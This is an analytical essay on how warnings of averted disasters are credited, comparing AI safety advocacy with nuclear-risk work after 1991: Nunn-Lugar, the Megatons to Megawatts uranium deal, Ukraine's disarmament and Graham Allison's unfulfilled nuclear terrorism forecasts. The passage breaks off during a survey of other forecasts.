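# Credit for averted disasters: AI safety work and the reputations of nuclear-risk advocates

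## Why an averted disaster leaves little evidence of who averted it

If people who warn of a disaster succeed in preventing it, the world afterwards looks much as it would have if the danger had never been real. Governments, journalists and historians then have to judge the warning without the event that would have tested it. Their judgement affects reputations and can affect budgets, since officials who think the last precautions were a waste have less reason to pay for the next ones.

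In November 2026, Portugal's government closed schools and non-essential public services as Storm Charles approached, after forecasters warned of dangerous winds and heavy rain. The storm did less damage than many people had feared, and the opposition accused the government of an expensive overreaction, as Pande reports in *The Preparedness Paradox* (2026). The danger from a storm is easier to assess than the danger in 1993 that a Russian guard would sell a warhead, because weather stations measure the wind whether or not schools are open, and no instrument measures the likelihood of such a sale.

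### Four explanations for a quiet outcome

When a group warns of a disaster, a government spends money to prevent it, and the disaster doesn't happen, there are four possible explanations. The baseline risk, meaning the probability of the disaster without further prevention, may have been low from the start. The people who gave the warning may have lowered the risk, by their own work or by persuading others to act. Someone else may have lowered it, perhaps without hearing the warning. Or the risk may have stayed high, and the disaster was avoided by luck. More than one of these can be true in the same case. Unless the risk was very high, a decade without the disaster is likely under all four explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one over the others.

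The political scientist John Mueller has long favoured the low baseline. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) compares present fears about AI with a century of earlier alarms. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. Mueller's examples show that eminent people have often been too gloomy. They are much weaker evidence about why no nuclear war happened, because deterrence, arms control or luck would have left the same list of failed predictions.

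Luck is hardest to detect when the disaster would have killed everyone who might report it. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) compares two imaginary civilisations that face the same yearly chance of an asteroid strike. One pays for monitoring and deflection, sees the asteroids deflected, and concludes that its policy works. The other does nothing, and as long as no asteroid hits, its people also conclude that their policy works. If one does hit, nobody is left to change their mind. Neglect therefore looks better to the people who practise it than it is. The argument is sound for extinction but has little force for smaller disasters. A terrorist bomb in one city would leave billions of observers, so the absence of such a bomb is evidence about the risk, even if weak.

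During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasili Arkhipov, an officer aboard a Soviet submarine, refused to agree to the firing of a nuclear torpedo. The leaders who had let the crisis get that far were lucky that Arkhipov was on that submarine, but the refusal was his own act and can be credited to him. The Future of Life Institute (2017), an American non-profit that campaigns on nuclear weapons and AI, called it "perhaps the most valuable individual contribution to human survival in modern history". It gave Arkhipov a posthumous prize 55 years later and noted that very few people had heard of him.

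### The preparedness paradox and the self-defeating prophecy

The preparedness paradox occurs when successful preparation limits the harm and people then take the small harm as proof that the preparation was unnecessary. Before the phrase had this meaning, General Omar Bradley used it at a congressional hearing in 1949 to describe how a country can bankrupt itself by paying for the army it needs.

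In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. The captain of the Titanic is blamed for hitting the iceberg, but Tabarrok doubts that anyone would have given him much credit for missing it. The argument holds only if belief leads to action and the action works, which Tabarrok leaves implicit. If everyone believes the prophet but the remedy fails, the disaster still happens and the forecast proves correct. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests why people so easily fail to give credit for prevention. Before the year 2000, the public heard a great deal about computer failures and little about the programmers who were fixing them.

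A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that causes people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. The biblical Jonah ran away from delivering one, for fear that the people of Nineveh would repent and God would spare them, which is what happened when he finally spoke. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the process in 1936 under the name "suicidal prophecy". Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, calls it the mirror image of the self-fulfilling kind and remarks that it has had little attention. Biggs's own analysis covers only self-fulfilling prophecies, but it carries over with one change. In a self-fulfilling prophecy,

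1. people believe that something is so;
2. they act on the belief;
3. their action makes it so.

Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misread the sequence and suppose the belief was true all along. Depositors who empty a sound bank, for example, think they have escaped from an unsound one. In a self-defeating prophecy, step 3 is reversed, and the matching error is to suppose that the belief was false all along. This error, which people make after the event, is the preparedness paradox. People can also make it without a prophecy, as when a town that has never flooded stops maintaining the levee that kept it dry.

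Biggs's counterfactual test for a self-fulfilling prophecy is whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. For a warning, the test is whether the disaster would have happened if nobody had believed the warning. If it would not have happened anyway, the prophecy was wrong rather than self-defeating.

Many writers call all of this the "prevention paradox", but the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a different problem under that name in 1981: a measure that brings a large benefit to a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. In one set of figures that Rose used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of bearing a child with Down's syndrome, about 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78 per cent of all births and so 51 per cent of the affected children. Mothers of 40 and over had many times the risk but only 13 per cent of the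 affected children. A programme limited to the people at highest risk would miss most of the cases, while a programme for everybody would make no noticeable difference to nearly everyone in it. Rose's paradox holds even if the whole population understands that the programme works.

People confused the two ideas during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020 the virologist Christian Drosten explained that German intensive care units were half empty because early testing had helped to stop the epidemic. He complained that people were now claiming the country had overreacted and, as CodeBlue quotes him, called this the "prevention paradox", though he was describing the preparedness paradox. Rose also recognized the problem of credit, observing that preventive medicine produces few grateful patients because its successes are non-events.

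### Accuracy, contribution and credit

People often treat three judgements about someone who gave a warning as one: accuracy, contribution and credit. Accuracy is whether events matched the forecast. If the forecast applied only under a stated condition, such as "on the current path", a change of path means that events can't prove it wrong. Contribution is how much a person or programme lowered the risk. Credit is the public or professional recognition they receive, whether or not it matches their contribution.

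All three were separate in the case of Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who died in March 2026 at 93. In a 1967 article that grew into the book *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed humanity is over". He predicted that vast famines would come between 1970 and 1985 and that hundreds of millions of people would starve, according to the passage reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*. Famine on that scale did not come. Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* attributes this largely to the Green Revolution, the campaign that brought high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and machinery to poorer countries.

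Ehrlich's forecast was therefore wrong, and he had attached no conditions that could excuse it. It also doesn't look like a self-defeating prophecy, because the work that won Norman Borlaug, a leader of the Green Revolution, the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize was well under way before Ehrlich's book came out in 1968. Ehrlich's contribution to averting those famines was small at best. Yet the book sold three million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* about 20 times, according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth*. He also won many scientific awards, though some were for his research in evolutionary biology. Borlaug, who shared Ehrlich's worry about population growth, helped avert the famines and received credit for it.

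The philosopher Hans Jonas defended people in Ehrlich's position. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas wrote that the purpose of a prophecy of doom is to avert the doom, and that mocking the "alarmists" later because things turned out well would be "the height of injustice". Jonas was right that a failed forecast does not prove the forecaster was wrong to warn people. But anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen can use the same defence, even if the disaster was never going to happen. It helps a particular person only when there is separate evidence that the warning changed what people did, and that those changes helped avert the disaster.

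### What counts as evidence of a reputation

Credit is easier to observe than contribution because it leaves records, usually obituaries, prizes, histories, later budgets and opinion polls. Each kind of record is misleading in a different way.

Obituaries tend to be favourable. *Dying for charisma* (2016), a University of Queensland study, examined almost 2.5 million articles about 48 heads of state who died in office and found that the press was on average twice as likely to link them with charisma after their deaths. In *The Death Positivity Bias* (2025), Chandaman ran seven experiments on how people rate ordinary strangers described as living or dead. The dead earned more respect when the description was ambiguous, but a neutral description produced no difference. Across the experiments, the effect was most reliable for morality and least reliable for competence. If that pattern carries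 over to public figures, which Chandaman did not test, an obituary is more likely to exaggerate a campaigner's morality than their effectiveness.

The bias has limits. When Ehrlich died, the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* (2026) called him a "false prophet". A subtler fault is that obituaries don't make clear who did what. *Medical obituaries and compulsive reading* points out that crediting a scientist with hundreds of papers doesn't show how much the scientist contributed to them.

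Death does not usually bring an obscure person lasting attention either. In *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, West, Leskovec and Potts (2021) followed mentions of 2,362 people for a year before and a year after they died. News coverage of the median person peaked in the first month at about 95 times its earlier level, and after that month it was back where it had been. Long-term gains were smallest for leaders and largest for artists. The mentions counted could be hostile. The sample also included only people who already had some coverage while alive, so someone who quietly prevented an accident would probably not be in it.

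Prizes give explicit credit, but they reflect the interests of whoever awards them. The award that went to Arkhipov is worth $50,000 and is meant for people who did great good "without receiving much recognition at the time", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award*. A prize with those terms will always go to neglected heroes, so it is good evidence that the institute admires them but poor evidence of what anyone else thinks. The institute also campaigns on AI, and in 2024 it gave the award to three pioneers of computer ethics and AI safety (*Laying the foundations for ethics and safety in computing and AI*, 2024).

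Histories can leave people out because their ideas succeeded. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". As Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, a field absorbs an idea so completely that people keep using it but stop naming whoever thought of it. Merton was writing about scholarship, but the same can happen with a safety practice. Once every storage site has a fence and an inventory, few people ask who first argued for them.

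Budgets show what governments will pay for, which is a useful check on what they say. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025) discusses Tabarrok's example of the American stockpile of protective equipment, which was badly inadequate when Covid-19 arrived. The shortage is evidence of weak support for preparation, but not of what anyone thought of the people who had called for it. A falling budget can equally mean that the job is finished or that another programme had more support in the legislature. Opinion polls measure attitudes directly, but mostly attitudes to a threat or an institution, and a poll about Arkhipov would mainly show that people did not know his name.

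### The nuclear-risk advocates and AI safety

AI safety work is the research, testing, safeguards and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Its supporters have compared AI risk to nuclear risk, most visibly in a 2023 statement signed by hundreds of prominent people. The statement, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

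The nuclear-risk advocates of the 1990s and 2000s fall into three groups. The first worked to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, chiefly through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began in 1991, funded this work, and was later formally named Cooperative Threat Reduction. The second group, whose best-known member is the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, forecast nuclear terrorism. They feared "loose nukes", poorly guarded weapons or bomb material that someone could steal or sell. The third group campaigned for abolition and for de-alerting, which means changing missile forces so that nobody can launch them within minutes. Some people belonged to more than one group. Sam Nunn, the senator whose name the programme carries, later called publicly for a world without nuclear weapons. The groups also left different evidence by which to judge them. The forecasters made claims with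 dates attached, the campaigners asked for changes that governments mostly declined to make, and the people who secured the Soviet arsenal left the fullest record of work done.

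## Securing the Soviet nuclear arsenal after 1991

At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union had about 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons in 14 of its 15 republics, according to the article *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison, 2018). These were smaller bombs, shells and short-range missiles meant for a battlefield. The article counts another 3,200 strategic weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, most of them on missiles aimed at American cities. The tactical weapons raised greater fears of theft because many of them would fit in a truck. Late in 1991, Moscow announced that it would store thousands of weapons in bunkers that experts thought were decrepit and staffed by impoverished guards, according to The Tech's *From warheads to cheap energy*.

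That December Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary, said on television that if the Soviets did an excellent job and kept control of 99 per cent of their weapons, there could still be "as many as 250 that they were not able to control". The figure comes from applying an assumed loss rate of 1 per cent to 25,000 weapons, although Allison calls it a prediction. Neither Cheney nor anyone else had measured how many weapons were going missing. If none went missing, that doesn't show that Cheney was foolish to worry, or that somebody prevented the loss of 250 weapons.

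### How the programme got through Congress

Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest in August 1991 when hard-liners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Nunn flew there after the coup failed and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept command of the nuclear weapons throughout the coup. Gorbachev did not answer. The story comes from *The Nunn-Lugar Vision* (2012), a brochure from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn helped to found.

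Nunn's first attempt at a law failed. He worked with Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, who wanted to send the Soviet Union $1 billion in humanitarian aid. Their amendment would have let the Pentagon pay for that aid, for help storing and dismantling weapons, and for housing retired missile officers. The White House gave it little support, many members of Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in November.

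Meanwhile Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, had led a study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, of how control over the weapons might break down along with the country. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, had helped fund it. On 19 November, six days after the amendment was withdrawn, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to brief Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Carter and several Senate aides stayed afterwards to draft a new bill. Two days later Carter repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast, and within days the Senate passed the bill by 86 to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The law let the Pentagon transfer $400 million from its own accounts to securing the arsenal.

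Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, examined how much of this the foundations could claim. Several things besides Carter's briefing changed in the fortnight when the Senate went from hostile to supportive, so the failed amendment is a poor experimental control for the briefing's effect, though several histories treat it as one. Lugar's name gave the bill support from both parties, and the new version put weapons first and humanitarian aid second. Soviet officials and analysts had also come to Washington to ask for help, and one dissertation that Soskis consulted gives them the most credit for convincing the key senators that there was an emergency. Nunn's staff was already working on a similar scheme. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed such a law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. On that estimate, the study's value depends on how much the programme achieved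 in its first months.

### What the money paid for

In January 1992 Carter described the work in five stages, which the Cato Institute's *The Nunn-Lugar Act* lists:

1. count, tag and secure the weapons;
2. move them to perhaps 25 storage sites;
3. dismantle them;
4. put the nuclear material into long-term storage;
5. clean up the nuclear facilities.

The first stage never happened in the form Carter described, because Russia would not let Americans put tags on its warheads. Crews took warheads off their missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and trains carried them to Russia. Under the programme, American money went mainly towards this transport, better security at storage sites, and cutting up missiles, silos, bombers and submarines. In 1994 Nunn and Lugar travelled to the Arctic and watched shipyard workers dismantle Typhoon submarines, each of which had carried 20 missiles with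 10 warheads apiece.

In the same year, an American operation called Project Sapphire removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for dozens of bombs, from a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan where thieves might have reached it. *Doomsday Revisited*, published in the Times Higher Education Supplement in March 1995, reported that Iran had been trying to buy some of the material.

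The programme began slowly. Some members of the Russian parliament thought it was a way to steal Russia's secrets, and the agreement took effect in Russia only after President Boris Yeltsin shut the parliament down in October 1993. By March 1995 the United States had spent about $600 million of the $1.6 billion authorised, and the new Republican majority in Congress wanted to cut the rest. The totals in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) therefore cover two decades of work, most of it done after the initial alarm had passed.

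| | Soviet total, about 1994 | Done by 31 May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Storage sites with improved security | – | 24 | 24 |
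| Trainloads of weapons moved | – | 616 | 829 |

"Deactivated" means that crews took the warheads off their missiles or bombers. Russia dismantled the warheads itself and did not give the programme access to that work. The scorecard does not list tactical weapons, and its total of 13,300 warheads is smaller than the tactical arsenal alone. The scorecard is good evidence that the programme destroyed a great many launchers, but much weaker evidence about theft, because thieves would have been more interested in a nuclear artillery shell than in an intercontinental missile.

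Critics at the Cato Institute argued in the mid-1990s that the programme had achieved very little and that its money freed funds in the Russian army's budget for new weapons and the war in Chechnya. The scorecard is adequate evidence against the first charge, which was fair when they made it, but not against the second. American aid could free Russian money only if it paid for work that Russia would otherwise have funded itself. To the extent that the aid did free money for the war, Russia would have destroyed the missiles anyway, and the programme deserves less credit for their destruction.

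### Thomas Neff and the uranium deal

In 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on the uranium market, thought of a way to give Russia a reason to guard its bomb material. Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel is about 5 per cent. Neff proposed that Russia dilute its weapons uranium into reactor fuel, using uranium with much less uranium-235, and sell it to the United States for use in power stations. Nobody can make a bomb from the diluted fuel without enriching it again. Neff calculated that the fuel from a typical weapon would be worth about $500,000, according to Lewis & Clark College's *The Power of a Transformative Idea*. The money would go to the closed cities where Russia's weapons scientists lived, because they were the people most able to sell a bomb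 or the knowledge to make one.

On 19 October 1991 Neff attended a meeting of American and Soviet scientists at a Washington hotel. Viktor Mikhailov, the head of the Soviet weapons complex, was a chain-smoker and had to stay in the corridor. Neff took the proposal to him there, and Mikhailov asked how much uranium he could sell. Neff knew little about Soviet production and suggested 500 tonnes. Mikhailov said he could do that. The New York Times published Neff's article, "A Grand Uranium Bargain", five days later.

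The US government did nothing for months. Neff told Combs (2013, *The End of the HEU Deal*) that he then wrote to Mikhailov, saying American officials would find it easier to respond to a Russian proposal than to make one. Neff admitted that this claim was "stretching things a bit", but Mikhailov came to Washington with a proposal in July 1992. Bush announced an agreement in August, and the Clinton administration signed it in February 1993. The first shipment arrived in 1995 and the last in December 2013.

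The Megatons to Megawatts deal turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel and earned Russia about $17 billion. The usual figure of 20,000 warheads is an estimate based on 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead, not a count. Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* put the total at about 25,000 weapons, and Neff told Combs that it was between 20,000 and 30,000. The tonnage is more reliable because American monitors could check the blending. Accounts of how much electricity the fuel supplied also differ. Federal officials said that it had supplied nearly 10 per cent of American electricity for 15 years, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Final milestone in U.S.-Russian partnership converting nuclear warheads into fuel* (2013). The energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, rounded this up to one light bulb in ten for two decades, in a statement quoted in Power Magazine's *20,000 Nuclear Weapons Later, Megatons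 to Megawatts Program Complete*.

The deal nearly collapsed in 1998. Russia could charge for both the natural uranium in each shipment and the work of enriching it. The government-owned American company that bought the fuel paid promptly for the enrichment, but its contract let it delay payment for the uranium, about a third of the money, until 2013. In 1996 Congress gave Russia the right to sell that uranium itself. Two years later the US government sold the company to private investors, after giving it large stocks of government uranium that the company planned to sell in the same market. Analysts cut their price forecasts by up to 40 per cent, and the three Western firms that had provisionally agreed to buy Russia's uranium asked for new terms. In September Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that he was about to announce the end of the deal, and Clinton talked him out of it.

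This account comes from the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, which Neff wrote. It presents the privatisation as a blunder by people who ignored Neff's warnings, and Treasury officials would no doubt have described it differently. But later events support Neff's main point. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, whom Neff had lobbied, obtained $325 million to buy 11,000 tonnes of the uranium, and the three firms signed in March 1999. Neff made 20 trips to the former Soviet Union between 1991 and 2003 to keep the arrangement going.

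Neff's claim to the idea is unusually well documented, since he published it nine months before Russia formally proposed it. Stanford Magazine's *His Idea Led to 20,000 Fewer Russian Nukes* (2025) quotes Frank von Hippel, the Princeton physicist who invited Neff to the Washington meeting, as saying that he and others trying to deal with the Soviet stockpile needed ideas and "didn't have any of our own". In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel recalls describing the deal as something "one can really credit to a non-governmental individual".

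Other people were necessary too. Jeffrey Hughes, who interviewed von Hippel, had worked on the deal in government and later read declassified records. According to Hughes, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov promoted the idea in Moscow and briefed Bush's national security adviser. Yeltsin raised it with Bush at Camp David in February 1992. Cheney, who two months earlier had worried in public about 250 missing weapons, objected that the United States already had enough highly enriched uranium, and the adviser had to explain that the uranium could be made into fuel.

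### Who received the credit

Nunn and Lugar received plenty of recognition in Washington. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's brochure reprints praise from George W. Bush, Barack Obama and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and Hamburg compares the programme with the Marshall Plan. In December 2012 the defense secretary, Leon Panetta, made a surprise appearance at a symposium honouring them (Pellerin, 2012, *Officials Praise Nunn-Lugar Threat Reduction Program*). Lugar received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 2013, and the US Navy later named a destroyer after each man.

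Much of this praise came from people who had taken part. Ashton Carter, who had written the study and helped to draft the law, presided as defense secretary when the U.S. Department of Defense marked the programme's 25th anniversary with awards to its founders and a Pentagon room named after the two senators. The agency that ran the programme produced its official history, *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014). The MacArthur Foundation, which had funded some of the research, uses the programme as a key example of its own work. None of this makes the praise false, but people outside the field were not necessarily impressed. Russia Matters is an exception to the emphasis on Americans. It commends Yeltsin for the "courage and foresight" to sign the agreement that let the programme into Russia and notes that Vladimir Putin later agreed to a deadline for security work.

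Lugar's work on the programme did not persuade Indiana voters to keep him. In May 2012, after 35 years in the Senate, he lost the Republican primary to Richard Mourdock, the state treasurer, by about 61 per cent to 39. Lugar was 80 and no longer had a home in Indiana, and an election board had ruled that he could not vote from the address of a house he had sold in 1977. Conservative groups spent heavily against him. In a statement after the defeat, Lugar listed the votes he thought had hurt him: those for the bank bailout, aid to car makers, two of Obama's Supreme Court nominees and the New START arms treaty with Russia. He added that opponents had used his work with Obama against him.

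Foreign policy therefore played a part, though probably not the largest one. New START was the only item on Lugar's list that concerned nuclear weapons, and it was separate from the programme that carried his name. Lugar's connection with Obama had more to do with the programme, because in 2005 he had taken Obama, then a new senator, to inspect Russian nuclear sites. There is little sign that voters were angry about the securing of Soviet warheads, but that work did not protect Lugar when they were angry about other things, and his reputation for foreign affairs made it easier to portray him as having left Indiana behind.

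When Lugar died in April 2019, the Associated Press mentioned both his disarmament work and his lost election in the first sentence of its obituary. The defeat had not damaged his standing among people who wrote about foreign policy, and may have helped it, because Mourdock then lost the seat to a Democrat.

Neff's recognition came mostly from other physicists. The American Physical Society gave him its Leo Szilard Award in 1997 for proposing the uranium agreement and working to keep the purchases on track, according to the citation reproduced in Columbia University's *Thomas L. Neff*. His old college named him its distinguished alumnus. Yet when the last shipment arrived, The Tech, carrying a New York Times profile, called the deal a remarkable but little-known chapter of atomic history and noted that few people knew Neff's name. Laws usually carry their sponsors' names, but the uranium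 deal became known as Megatons to Megawatts, so people who heard of it by that name would have had no reason to hear of Neff.

Neff died in July 2024, aged 80, leaving an unfinished book about the deal. The New York Times obituary said the deal had produced "one of the greatest peace dividends of all time", according to MIT News, which also noted an obituary in The Washington Post. Specialists had known for decades what Neff had done, but most readers of the obituaries had probably never heard of him.

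### Why no loose weapon has turned up

Allison writes that 25 years after the Soviet collapse "not a single loose nuclear weapon has been discovered", and gives most of the credit to Nunn, Lugar and the cooperation they made possible. Allison worked on the Soviet arsenal as a Pentagon official in 1993 and 1994, so he is partly judging his own work. He may still be right, but the dates pose a problem.

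According to Allison, the programme provided the means to ensure that all the tactical weapons went back to Russia. The last of them left Ukraine in May 1992. Russia signed its main agreement with the programme the following month, and the agreement had little effect before late 1993. The Russian military therefore relied largely on its own trains and guards to collect these weapons, which were the most attractive to a thief, from the other republics during the months when the state was weakest. The American offer may have encouraged the new governments to cooperate, but most of the American equipment arrived after the withdrawal was over, so it can't explain the withdrawal.

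Russia also had strong reasons to keep control of its weapons, since a stolen warhead was at least as likely to go off in Moscow as in New York. A specialised directorate of the defence ministry had guarded the weapons for decades. Neff expected Russia to guard them well without American supervision, because it could earn money by dismantling them and selling the uranium. Cheney and others in Washington doubted that Russia could secure them without help, but Neff's prediction was more accurate for the tactical weapons.

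Nuclear material was harder to track than warheads. A warhead is a single object with a serial number, while bomb uranium and plutonium are kept as powder, metal and scrap in laboratories and factories, where a few missing grams can pass for a measuring error. In 1994 police in Germany seized smuggled material that they believed had come from the former Soviet Union, and in February 1995 an analyst from the US Congress's technology office told a scientific meeting that newer samples contained more plutonium and highly enriched uranium. This contradicts Neff's later statement to Combs that no weapons material went astray, and it is the best evidence that the baseline risk was real, because somebody had got past the guards.

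The programme's contribution is easiest to see in cases like Project Sapphire, which moved poorly secured uranium that Iran wanted from a known site to Tennessee. Nobody can prove that Iran would otherwise have obtained it, but the operation removed that possibility. The effect of the wider security work in Russia is harder to measure. By 2007, 83 per cent of the Russian facilities that stored weapons-usable material had received security improvements, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2007). Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, still ranked Russia fourth among the world's proliferation threats that year. Sixteen years after the law passed, about a sixth of the sites had not received the improvements and there was still no known theft of a weapon, so it is difficult to argue that the improvements alone prevented one.

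Russia had agreed in arms treaties to eliminate many of its missile launchers, and others were wearing out. But it was nearly bankrupt, and dismantling a submarine safely is expensive. American money most likely made the destruction of these launchers faster and cleaner. Without it, some old submarines might have rusted at their docks with fuel still in the reactors, though it is less likely that Russia would have kept them in service.

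Some weapons may also have gone missing and never been found. Alexander Lebed, a former Russian security chief, said in 1997 that more than 100 small portable bombs were unaccounted for. The Russian government denied it, and no such bomb has ever appeared. Since Americans never tagged or counted the warheads, outsiders have had to rely on Russia's own account of its inventory. Old warheads need regular maintenance, so a lost one becomes less likely to work each year.

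Cooperation mostly stopped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in 2018 Allison still knew of no loose weapon. That favours the view that Russian custody was sound, though the fences, locks and accounting systems that the United States had paid for remained. The programme probably lowered the risk of losing bomb material a good deal, and the risk of losing complete weapons rather less. Some admirers credit it with the absence of loose warheads, but they have less evidence for that than for its other achievements.

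### Ukraine's disarmament

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, the third largest arsenal in the world. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia. The uranium deal helped make this possible. Neff told Combs that in December 1991 he had explained to Ukraine's defence minister that the uranium was worth a lot of money. Under the 1994 agreement, Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations in exchange for the warheads. Nunn-Lugar money helped pay to eliminate the missiles and silos.

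In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the United Nations Security Council if anyone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but none of them promised to fight for Ukraine. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996, and for nearly 20 years most people who discussed the agreement counted it among the programme's successes.

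Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, when it invaded in 2022. Some people came to see the disarmament as a mistake and blamed the Americans who had pressed for it. Clinton came close to agreeing in an April 2023 interview with the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. He said that he felt "terrible about it", that he had persuaded the Ukrainians to disarm, and that none of them believed Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept the weapons.

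Condemning the decision only because of what Russia did two decades later would be outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its results instead of by what people knew when they made it. But one prominent critic, the political scientist John Mearsheimer, objected at the time. His article "The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent," published in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 1993, argued that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces and that no Western country would give it a serious guarantee. He concluded that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter a Russian attack, so the United States should stop pressing Ukraine to surrender them. His argument about guarantees has held up well. He also thought Ukraine was unlikely to hand its weapons to Russia whatever the Americans wanted, and he was proved wrong about that within a year.

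Defenders of the agreement reply that Ukraine never had a deterrent to give up. The missiles were on its territory, but Moscow held the launch codes. To gain operational control, Ukraine's engineers would have had to replace or bypass the code locks, build a command system, and then maintain warheads without a factory to make replacements. Russia might have attacked before they finished, and the United States and Europe would probably have cut off money that the new country badly needed.

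This is a strong reply to the claim that Ukraine gave away 1,900 usable warheads in 1994 for mere written assurances, but a weaker one to Mearsheimer, who was recommending that Ukraine build a deterrent over time. Ukraine had one of the Soviet Union's main missile factories and many trained engineers, so it might have had a working weapon by 2014 even though it lacked the codes in 1993. The dispute depends on whether Ukraine, poor, isolated and next to an alarmed Russia, could have survived the years in between, and nobody can answer that with much confidence.

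Ukraine might have held out for a firmer promise instead of keeping the weapons or accepting the terms it got, although there is little reason to think the United States would have offered one. If the negotiators deserve blame, it is more for letting vague assurances be treated as protection than for removing the warheads.

Critics of the disarmament also have to consider the danger that first worried Nunn. In 2012, after the first international nuclear security summit, Ukraine gave up the last of its weapons-usable uranium, about 15 bombs' worth, some of which had been in Sevastopol and Kharkiv. Two years later Russia took Sevastopol, and armed groups were seizing government buildings in eastern Ukraine. Allison asks what would have happened to the uranium if it had still been there.

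## Forecasts of nuclear terrorism that did not come true

Allison's 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* claimed that a terrorist attack with a nuclear bomb was inevitable on the current path, but also that governments could prevent it with affordable measures. These claims seemed to contradict each other, and The National Interest's review, *Preventing the Unthinkable*, remarked that Allison used the word "inevitable" but did not mean it. Referees who read the manuscript warned that officials in Washington would want to know how likely an attack was now, so Allison added an estimate that an attack within ten years was "more likely than not". No such attack has happened.

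### The wording of the forecast

Critics quote Allison as predicting an attack on America, but Allison's 2018 article describes a forecast of an attack anywhere in the world. The evidence better supports the critics. Mueller (2012), in *Terror predictions*, quotes the prediction from page 15 of Allison's book, which refers to an attack "on America". A Kirkus review on the publisher's page for the book quotes another sentence with the same phrase. Allison (2004), in *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, wrote of an attack "on the United States", as did a summary from the Belfer Center, the Harvard institute that Allison directed.

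By April 2008, Allison had widened the target. He wrote in *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, published in The Washington Times, that the book had concerned an attack on "one of the great cities of the world" by 2014. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), he cited page 15 for this wider version.

The change doesn't affect whether the forecast came true, but it does affect how bold the forecast was. An attack somewhere in the world is at least as likely as an attack on America, and probably more likely, since attacks on Moscow or London would also count. The 2018 version therefore makes the original look more cautious than it was.

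Allison had already given a similar warning in April 1995, when he wrote in The Washington Post that, without "a determined program of action", there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended.

### Other forecasts from the same years

Many well-informed people agreed with Allison. William Perry, a former defense secretary, put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within six years at even in August 2004. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in March 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20 per cent a year. At a constant rate, that is 89 per cent over ten years, though Econlib (2011) gives 87 per cent.

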